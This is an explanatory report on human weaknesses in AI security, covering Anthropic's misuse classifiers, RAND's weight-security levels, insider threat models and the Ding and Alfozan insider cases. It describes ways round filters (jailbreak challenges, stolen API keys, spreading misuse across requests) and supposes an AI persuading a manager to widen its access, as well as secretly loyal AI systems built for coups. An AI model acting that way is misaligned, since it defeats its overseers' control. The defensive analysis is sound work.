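# Human Weaknesses in AI Safety and Security: Insider Misuse, Social Engineering and Over-Reliance

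## How technical safeguards for AI depend on people

Human weaknesses in AI safety and security are the ways people who build, run and use AI systems can defeat the measures meant to keep those systems from causing harm. A technical safeguard is a measure of this kind that is built into an AI system or its infrastructure. For example, access controls limit who can reach a model, sandboxes confine what a program can touch, and misuse filters block requests for dangerous help, such as a working attack on someone's computer network. A technical failure is a harmful result of a flaw in the software, the model or the safeguard itself. In the failures examined here, a person misuses access, falls for a deception or trusts an AI system too much, and the software may still work as its designers intended.

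### A misuse filter and the people around it

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published enough about its misuse filters for readers to follow one from design to use. In June 2026 it released one underlying model as two products. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations, with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the central part of the filter, a set of classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block the ones that look harmful.

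People shape a classifier from the start. For an earlier classifier against biological weapons, staff sorted uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but close to dangerous, and clearly harmless. They generated example conversations of each kind and trained the classifier on them. Staff also choose how much harmless traffic to block in order to catch harmful traffic, a setting Anthropic calls the safety margin. They made it wider for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. When Amazon researchers still got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted more false alarms in ordinary coding.

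Getting past such a filter directly is difficult. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an early version of the filter. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The report also lists ways to avoid the filter altogether. An attacker could pass the vetting for trusted customers, or steal a trusted customer's API key (the code that lets a program use the model). Anthropic considers this unlikely because it vets those customers and monitors their use. Still, the 50-hour figure measures only how hard the filter is to beat, and the model's security also depends on the people who vet customers and protect API keys.

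The engineer who maintains a model's filter can weaken it directly or copy the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can alter the model and run it without the filter. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's checks on such engineers. Some code changes need additional reviews, and every change to the most sensitive code must carry a cryptographic signature. An employee who wants access to the weights must present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires. These controls are sensible, but the security standard behind them excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. That definition covers the engineers who could do the most damage. The company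 also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do.

People must also decide who can work without the full filter, since security professionals have legitimate reasons to write attack code. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of relaxed blocking for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier in two days and for the middle tier, which covers offensive testing, in two weeks. It reviews the top tier with the US government. Anthropic vets the organisation, but approval usually takes effect only after an administrator at the customer switches the access on and chooses who gets it. That administrator can later add people from the team named in the original form without a new application, up to 75 in the middle tier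 and 25 in the top one. Applicants for these two tiers attest that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices.

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group used this access and some leaked knowledge of the company's habits to guess where the model was. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* notes that they did not exploit a traditional software vulnerability. The security executive David Lindner was not surprised. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but he thought thousands of people inside them could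 probably use it.

Some misuse gets past any classifier, for instance when a user spreads it over many innocent-looking requests. Catching it depends on the people who review alerts, and they may dismiss a true one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) gives this job to a Safeguards Team, which can warn users or limit, suspend or end their access. Reviewers can act only on what the system flags and the company can see, and some customers do not let the company keep their conversations. The verification programme requires human review of automated flags by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support such review, so for now only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer tool meant to close the gap by flagging misuse across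 many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

The last person in the chain is the user who approves an action. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with software tools, may ask the user before it deletes a file or sends data out of the company, and go ahead if the user agrees. A user who answers many such requests pays less and less attention to each, a decline known as approval fatigue. People also approve finished work. A security firm that uses Claude for clients under the verification programme must have its own staff review results before handing them over, and this safeguard depends on how carefully they read. Reviewers also need the power to act on what they notice. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described a case in which people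 could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

A mistake may cause harm long after it is made. An engineer's temporary bypass, or access that an administrator forgot to revoke, can sit unused for months until somebody steals the right password. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrows the psychologist James Reason's distinction between the "active failure" that directly causes an accident and the several "latent failures" that usually lie behind it. Investigators who look only at the active failure will miss the latent ones.

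### Betrayal, deception and misplaced trust

Here, "insider" means anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what AI security can learn from the vetting and monitoring of staff, uses the word only for someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The wider definition is more convenient for this subject because most insiders betray nobody, and attackers often exploit the honest ones.

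Insider misuse is the deliberate use of authorised access for a purpose the person knows the organisation has not allowed. The definition applies whatever the motive, so it covers both an engineer who sells model weights and one who disables a filter out of conviction.

In social engineering, an outsider, a colleague or an AI system deceives or pressures a person into giving access, information or help. Phishing is social engineering by message, and spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. The victim typically intends to do the job properly and does not know who is really asking. Coercion is a less typical case because an employee under threat knows what is happening, but it still counts as social engineering because the intention is the attacker's.

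Over-reliance, which needs no attacker, means accepting an AI system's output or action when one should have checked or rejected it. The person means well and knows that a machine produced the advice, but misjudges how far to trust it. A well-studied form is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Martin and Mercer argue that a model that is nearly always right may be more dangerous in this respect than a less accurate one, because its record lets a serious falsehood pass unnoticed.

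Some real cases involve more than one of these categories. A foreign state may, for example, pay an employee to copy files. Although the plan came from outside, this is insider misuse because the employee acts knowingly. Martin and Mercer handle such cases by rating intention and outside influence separately. It seems right to base the label on intention because the remedy depends on it, and training people to spot fake messages would not stop an employee who is knowingly copying files for pay.

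Persuasion means changing a person's belief or action by argument or appeal, with or without deception, and it can lead to any of these failures. Using lies to get an administrator to grant access is social engineering. An engineer who is convinced by an honest argument to remove a filter against orders commits insider misuse. A chatbot's confident explanation can produce over-reliance. The persuader may itself be an AI system. Martin and Mercer imagine one that gets a manager to widen its access by claiming it cannot do its work otherwise.

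Dependence is a lasting need for an AI system that develops slowly, through lost skill or emotional attachment. It makes over-reliance persistent rather than occasional. Someone who can no longer do a task cannot properly check the system's work on it. Hatim Rahman, who studies organisations, told the National Academies workshop that routine use can lead to over-reliance and reduce contact between colleagues, and that the combination can break down oversight and the passing on of expertise.

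### Two routes past a safeguard

A small model helps in thinking about how much the human side matters. Suppose an attacker can get past a safeguard either by beating the technology, with probability *t*, or by going through a person, with probability *h*. The safeguard holds only if both routes stay closed. If the routes are independent, so that what happens on one does not change the odds on the other, the chance that both stay closed is (1 − *t*)(1 − *h*). Therefore:

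total failure = 1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *h*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *t* is 1% and *h* is 10%. Total failure is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. Making the filter ten times better would cut *t* to 0.1% but total failure only to 10.1%, and even a perfect filter would leave it at 10%. Halving *h* with the original filter in place would bring total failure to just under 6%. This example doesn't show that failure is in fact more likely through human routes. If *t* were 10% and *h* 1%, improving the filter would help more than reducing *h*.

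The value of *h* also grows with the number of people who have access. If each person independently had a 1% chance of failing in a year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one failure would be 22% among 25 people, the limit for the top tier of Anthropic's programme, and 53% among 75. This calculation illustrates Lindner's remark about thousands of users and is a decent argument for seat limits.

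The independence assumption is weak. Overlap between the two routes hardly changes the total. With *t* at 1% and *h* at 10%, total failure lies between 10%, if every technical break coincides with a human one, and 11%, if the two never coincide. The larger problem is that a change in one route can affect the other. David Bates, a Harvard researcher on patient safety, worried at the National Academies workshop that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. If the tenfold better filter made staff relax and *h* rose from 10% to 12%, total failure would be 12.1%, higher than before the improvement. A stricter filter could also backfire by blocking more honest work and so driving more people to apply for exemptions.

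Independence matters most where a person serves as a second layer behind the technology, as the reviewer of alerts does. Harm then requires both to fail. With the same invented numbers, the chance of that is 1% of 10%, or 0.1%. But if the reviewer overlooks everything the filter overlooks, the chance rises back to 1% and the reviewer adds no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a larger example, with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. The overall chance of failure is one in ten if they always fail together, but one in ten billion if they fail independently.

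A single cause can disable several layers of protection at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft as it broke up, and the accident disabled three of them at once. One engineer who can both edit a filter and silence its alerts creates the same kind of risk, as does a single AI model that does several jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers software that AI systems write, defend and test, warns that these stages share blind spots. It also reports that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. In 2025, Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes. A human reviewer who relies on that help is, to some extent, no longer a separate layer of protection.

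### Kinds of evidence

Putting real values on *h* is difficult. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy", for both people and AI systems. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that when evidence is weak, governments may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. Several kinds of evidence are available, each with its own gaps.

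Threat models describe who might attack and by what route. They can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, but they do not show how often anyone will. Anthropic calls the abuse of a trusted customer's exemption unlikely, but this is a judgement that is not based on data about how often such abuse happens.

Case reports prove that a route works in practice, but they undercount incidents because capable insiders hide their actions and embarrassed organisations keep quiet. Cristina Banks, of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding staff for an accident-free record can teach them not to report accidents.

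Field experiments, such as mock phishing messages sent to employees, measure behaviour on an ordinary working day. The organisers write the messages and make them harmless, so the click rate does not show how often real attacks would cause a breach. Laboratory experiments give stronger evidence about cause, since researchers control what each participant sees and know which advice is wrong. However, participants usually have little at stake, so the results may not apply to a security team under pressure. The finding that AI-generated content can influence people as much as human writing comes from experimental settings, as Bengio and colleagues note.

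Records of use, such as logs of the actions that people let an agent take, cover many real decisions. However, they seldom show whether a given approval was a mistake, and the company that holds them chooses what to publish. Breach statistics cover many organisations but include only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Compilers must also classify each incident, and a breach in which a stolen password worked because a server was unpatched could count as either human or technical.

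## Threat models: what insiders could do

AI companies publish little about staff who betray them, so much of the thinking about insiders relies on threat models. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024). *Securing AI Model Weights* examines how someone might steal a model's weights and what it would take to stop them. It focuses on weights because a thief who has them avoids most of the expense of building a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while generating about 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. Companies and researchers still use the report's five security levels as a common scale.

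### How RAND drew up its list of attacks

RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, 12 security specialists from government and industry, four independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats. The team gathered possible attack routes from the interviews and from published work. It kept a route if it found that the route had been used in a real attack on any digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. This produced 38 routes in nine groups, ranging from unpatched software to a military raid on a data centre.

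The experts also scored each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each score roughly indicates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily taking them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the published scores are the team's estimate of the central opinion rather than a calculated average.

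Like other threat models, the list doesn't include frequencies. A route can be listed on the basis of one real case, and the scores don't account for how often anyone tries it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to bribe an employee succeeds one time in twenty. A company that faces one attempt a year has a 5% chance of a successful bribe, and a company that faces fifty independent attempts has a 92% chance, but both would get the same score. Without frequencies, the number of routes in a group also doesn't show the group's share of the risk.

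The list may also be too short. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The evidence is thinner on people than on software. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their views varied widely on how feasible it is to recruit or coerce staff.

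### Routes that run through people

Five of the 38 routes form a group called human intelligence. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, train a candidate to get a job at the company, gain leverage over the company through an investment or partnership, or obtain access with the approval of the company's leaders. Social engineering is a separate route, listed with other ways of stealing passwords. Several more routes rely on carelessness, such as an employee plugging in a USB stick left in the car park, writing down a password or forgetting an extra copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. RAND notes that insider threats appear in many of its groups, so any exact count of the human routes would be somewhat arbitrary.

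Recruiting an insider may be easier than it sounds, because the recruiter can lie about who they are and what they want. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help someone who poses as a campaigner for slower AI development. Others may not realise they are helping an attacker. RAND's bribery route includes employees who accept money to try what looks like a harmless new product, which is social engineering rather than insider misuse. A blackmailer can also create leverage by asking an employee for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threatening to report them for it. Getting an agent hired takes longer, but many employers look for similar qualities, so a state can train its agents first and choose the target later.

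Know-how is even harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give away an idea in a conversation or a conference talk, while weights are a very large file that has to leave through a cable or a device. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to the techniques and design ideas that make AI systems better, and listed 44 routes by which these could leak. The experts consulted for the paper rated the human routes as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance, so the ideas are worth stealing. The paper's main proposed defence is to divide up knowledge so that fewer people know all of it.

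### What the five security levels ask of staff

Each level in RAND's scheme describes the protection needed against one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the main requirements for staff at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Access | Vetting and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees only, with a log of who used the weights | Basic security training for new staff |
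| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | The whole relevant development team, using physical security keys | Regular training and mock attacks, such as phishing messages |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At most 20 people able to copy the weights, 50 with direct access on an isolated network and 100 with access that limits output | Background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access |
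| 4 | Most operations by leading state groups | No physical access for one or two people without further approval, and none for third parties | Monitoring on the model of the US programme for nuclear weapons personnel, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody alone with the system | Protection equivalent to that for top secret information, with guards and counterintelligence support for key people |

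Level 2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At level 3 the company no longer relies on employees' honesty, so two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and even authorised users cannot simply read the weights.

Researchers can work under that restriction if their code runs on a server that releases data very slowly. RAND gives the example of one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, a single thief would need a thousand months, or about 83 years, to take a one-terabyte model, but fifty researchers working together would need only 20 months. Compressed or partial weights may still work well, so the advice is to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data. The fifty researchers could then finish in two months. A cap on everyone's combined output therefore matters more than the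 personal quota. RAND also suggests a combined cap of 1% of the weights' size per year, at which rate taking a tenth of the data would require ten years.

The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

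### Where companies stand in 2026

Estimates of which security level AI companies have reached are hard to reconcile. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, rates the security of the leading companies as broadly equivalent to level 3. In *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda that draws on more than 20 experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that AI companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years. They expect level 5 to take at least five years and to require government help. Their estimate for level 3 suggests that at least some companies had not yet reached it.

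For insiders, the less generous estimate seems closer to the truth. Level 3 by definition includes protection against insiders. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its February 2026 risk report, still said its security could not handle sophisticated insiders. A company may have most of the level 3 measures and still be vulnerable to its own engineers.

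Outsiders see too little to settle the question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information. When a company gives assessors more access, it can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They do not think audits at that level are feasible yet.

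### Models available only inside a company

A stolen document is useful only to someone with the skill and time to act on it, whereas a capable model supplies much of the skill. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic used a version internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. During that time, a malicious employee with access could have used it for attacks that outsiders had no particular reason to expect. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing. These lack the safety filters on public products, so an insider with access to one doesn't have to get past them.

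Insiders could also steal or sabotage the model. If an insider copies the weights, the company permanently loses control of them, and whoever receives them can use the model to speed up their own AI research. AI companies use current models to produce training data and tests for the next ones, so an insider who corrupts this process could plant faults in later models. These may accumulate and be hard to detect.

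To assess these dangers, Delaney and colleagues ask whether an insider has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. (They apply the same test to AI models that misbehave on their own, which some researchers also call insiders.) A company can argue that its internal model adds little to what an insider could do with public models, but that argument weakens as internal models improve. It can also argue that its controls leave no opportunity, which is most credible if testers regularly try to defeat them. It is difficult to argue that no insider has a motive, because even excellent vetting misses some foreign agents.

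They want companies to report evidence on all three:

- For means, a company would compare how much its internal and public models help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It would also test whether the internal model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff.
- For motive, it would describe its background checks, list breaches of security rules and say how many people it had flagged as a concern, where employment and privacy law allows.
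- For opportunity, it would count the people with each kind of access, including access to versions with reduced filters. It would also report how it monitors use, whether staff can confidentially report that someone is targeting them, and how its defences perform against a simulated insider with a foreign state's support.

The company would update this report every three months, and within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined its earlier case for safety. Delaney and colleagues designed the scheme to fit California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two state laws require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for doing so. The EU code requires protection against insider threats, but applies only to companies that sign it.

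Under this proposal, the material on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of access rules and monitoring could help a thief. This precaution is reasonable, but it would also deny researchers the figures that threat models lack, such as the number of people flagged by companies each year. Regulators could publish totals across several companies without revealing any one company's defences. The reports would also be of little use to a regulator that lacked the staff to assess them.

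### The case against ordinary background checks

Gekker and colleagues argue that the checks most technology companies use are inadequate for staff who handle sensitive AI systems. They typically cover criminal records and past employment, but don't reveal whether someone has debts that a blackmailer could exploit, is in contact with a foreign intelligence service or is open to coercion. An investigation for a US government security clearance covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. It may include a lie-detector test, and applicants who give false answers can face legal penalties.

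They suggest two ways to bring such checks to AI companies. The government could extend its clearance process to researchers in sensitive roles, or investigators could use parts of it, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Either way, the company would repeat the checks periodically and when someone's access changed. It would also give people only the information their work requires, whatever their clearance.

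The evidence offered for this is suggestive at best. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to get US technology jobs, and a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Better identity checks might have stopped the operatives without any inquiry into finances or travel. Ding worked under his own name, and it is unclear what a deeper check would have found before Google hired him.

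Clearances also fail. RAND's own examples of human intelligence include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI. Both worked where vetting is far stricter than at any AI company. Vetting may well deter or screen out other people, who would not appear on any list of famous spies, but none of these works estimates how many.

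Three of the people behind the agenda, including its lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The agenda discloses that several of its recommendations could bring Irregular business. Personnel vetting is not among those listed, so this commercial interest matters less here than it does for the proposals on testing and audits. The experts ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance, which may be a better reason for caution.

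### What tighter control would cost

The most obvious drawback is slower research. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict rules can slow work and put off talented applicants. If only one cleared person can do a job, the rules can also make the company dependent on that person. For know-how, the upper levels may limit where researchers travel and whom they talk to, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting know-how to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does.

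Safety research could suffer too. Many tools for studying how a model works internally need full access to its weights, and RAND acknowledges that popular ones would break its level 3 rules. It proposes building interfaces that let researchers do most experiments without being able to copy the model, and keeping isolated rooms for work that needs complete freedom. This would reduce the harm to research, but someone has to build the interfaces first, and isolated rooms are expensive and difficult to scale.

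Vetting also harms innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company of 1,000 employees has one spy, and that its check catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of honest staff. The check would flag about 50 honest people and probably the spy, so anyone flagged has less than a 2% chance of being the spy. Dismissing everyone flagged would punish dozens of honest people to remove at most one spy, so a flag can justify only a closer look.

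RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of the cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to make it easy for colleagues to report concerns, but the study covered only convicted people, so it cannot show how many honest employees behave in similar ways.

The burden of vetting would fall unevenly by nationality. US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, while AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world. Even a lighter check that asks about foreign relatives and travel will flag more immigrants. The danger is sometimes real, since a state may threaten an employee's family at home, but that makes the employee a potential victim, and confidential help may protect the company better than exclusion would. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty, since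 the spies Montes and Hanssen were both American. It would be fairer to limit deep checks to the few roles that need them, judge each person's circumstances and allow appeals.

Stricter rules may also silence whistleblowers. At level 3, RAND suggests warning staff that the company monitors their use of the weights and may aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, even if it results from negligence. At level 4, preventing leaks takes priority over the company's other goals. An employee who wanted to show a regulator that a safety test had gone wrong might reasonably keep quiet. Level 3 also includes internal channels for reporting security risks, but these help only if management is not the problem. SB 53 legally protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A company that tightens its monitoring should tell staff plainly that such reports are exempt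 from its rules on leaks.

### When the insider is in charge

Access limits and vetting depend on the people who run them being trustworthy, but one of the 38 routes is that leaders may secretly sell or grant access to the weights. At level 4, RAND recommends vetting investors, giving the security team a veto over many decisions, and telling staff how to report a senior official outside the company, for instance to the FBI. These measures are mainly meant to keep the weights inside the company, where a leader could misuse a model without stealing it.

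Until now, anyone seizing power has needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Heads of government or of the armed forces could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. The leaders of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal to them, and those systems might pass every test before other institutions adopt them. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

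This case stretches the definition of insider misuse, which depends on what the organisation has allowed, because a chief executive may be the one who decides what is allowed. The limits then have to come from the law, the board or a government regulator, and the chief executive may be able to influence some of these too.

The argument depends on AI systems that can take over the work of soldiers and officials, and on governments letting them do it. A government that feared a coup could keep people in the decisive posts, although rivalry with other states might push it to automate those posts anyway. Leaders of an AI project would also need engineers to build a secret loyalty into the system and testers to overlook it. This becomes easier as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people would have to know.

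Competition is another obstacle, since a group with exclusive use of a powerful model may soon lose its lead. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, while outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before release. But Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, which would lengthen the lead again. Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind. Like the list of attack routes, this argument describes a possibility without estimating its probability.

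The remedies conflict with some measures against theft. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against this kind of misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems among several independent parties. Sharing a model creates more places to steal it from. Restricting access to a few dozen people makes theft harder, but it leaves fewer colleagues who might notice what a leader is doing and object. Independent auditors who can inspect how leaders use a model but cannot copy it would avoid much of this conflict.

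## Case reports: insiders at AI companies

Few accounts of insider misuse at AI companies are public. The best known involve a Google engineer who copied design documents, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging a meeting room, and xAI staff who changed the instructions for the company's chatbot, Grok. Only the Google case has gone to trial. The cases show which controls people got around and how their employers found out.

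### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he needed no special permission for much of what he later took. His lawyers argued at trial that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also called Google's system of confidentiality labels incoherent. They had a motive to stress these points, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The jury convicted Ding, but that doesn't mean the figure was wrong.

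According to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding moved more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between roughly May 2022 and April 2023. He did this by copying the contents of documents into Apple Notes and converting the notes to PDFs. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

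Google's monitoring of data leaving its network should have caught the uploads. According to the original 2024 indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection partly by pasting text into Notes and exporting it as PDFs. This probably worked because it created new files, which software that looks for known documents or their labels may not recognise. But it can't fully explain the failure, because sending files to a private account for a year creates a pattern of uploads regardless of what the files contain. Limiting who could open the documents would have been more dependable, as it doesn't rely on anyone noticing the copying. Office entry records didn't help either, because they could show only that Ding's badge was in the building. Prosecutors said he asked a former intern to swipe it while he was in China.

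According to the indictment, Ding made a further upload from China in early December 2023, and a Google investigator then questioned him. He said he wanted evidence of the work he had done. Late that month, Google found out that he had presented his start-up publicly in China to attract investors, and it locked him out of the network. The indictment says the company searched his past network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads. The evidence had been in Google's records for up to a year and a half, and apparently nobody had acted on it.

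The stolen documents described Google's custom AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department did not mention model weights in its account of the trade secrets. Prosecutors said the material would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". His lawyer said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell it. Google lost control of the documents, but if the lawyer is right, no competitor gained from them.

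In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, but only the theft convictions still stand. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

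On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex). The US government has also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

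The August ruling weakens Gekker and colleagues' use of this case to argue for deeper background checks, because what still stands in court is that Ding stole from his employer to get ahead in business. The timing also weakens their argument. Ding began copying three years after he joined, when a Chinese company was courting him, so even a thorough check in 2019 would have found no plan to steal. A repeated check, or a rule that staff must declare outside jobs, would have had a better chance of catching him, although he could have lied about the jobs.

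### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The claims about Abdulrahman Alfozan's conduct are allegations that no jury has heard. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. The prosecution's account comes mainly from an FBI agent's sworn statement in October 2026 and court filings in November.

Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the executive conference room or join meetings there. Only executives and their assistants could book it. But his job gave him access to the company's offices and to an internal AI agent that answers employees' questions about the company.

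*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that around mid-August Alfozan allegedly asked that agent which meeting rooms held six or more people, which ones would host important meetings and where external partners usually met. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who from OpenAI was likely to meet Saudi ministers. In late September someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged, to design a small audio recorder with encrypted storage. Prosecutors say Alfozan hid such a device behind the room's television on about 28 September.

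It is hard to say which safeguard should have stopped this. An internal assistant that refused to say which rooms hold six people would be useless, and any new employee might ask where visitors are received. The questions look suspicious only together, and perhaps only to someone who already knows about the recorder. Still, using the agent seems to have changed the search, because a colleague asked where the executives meet might have wondered why, while the agent simply answered. The agent also kept a record, which is now part of the evidence against the engineer. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the prompts had alerted it before it found the device, but had no answer by publication.

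The physical controls were weaker. The rule about who could book the room didn't keep people out of it, and the room had no camera when someone planted the device. A routine search for recording devices would probably have been the most useful measure, because it works no matter who planted them.

OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, plugged into a USB port on the back of the television and wrapped in toilet paper. The company brought in the FBI, and by 5 October there was a camera in the room, which that day filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Security staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second circuit board of the same make. The footage suggests that he knew where to look. Some news reports say it shows him planting the device, but OpenAI had found the device by then. Prosecutors' evidence that he planted it consists of the chatbot records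 and footage from cameras elsewhere in the office, which placed him near the room on ten days in September.

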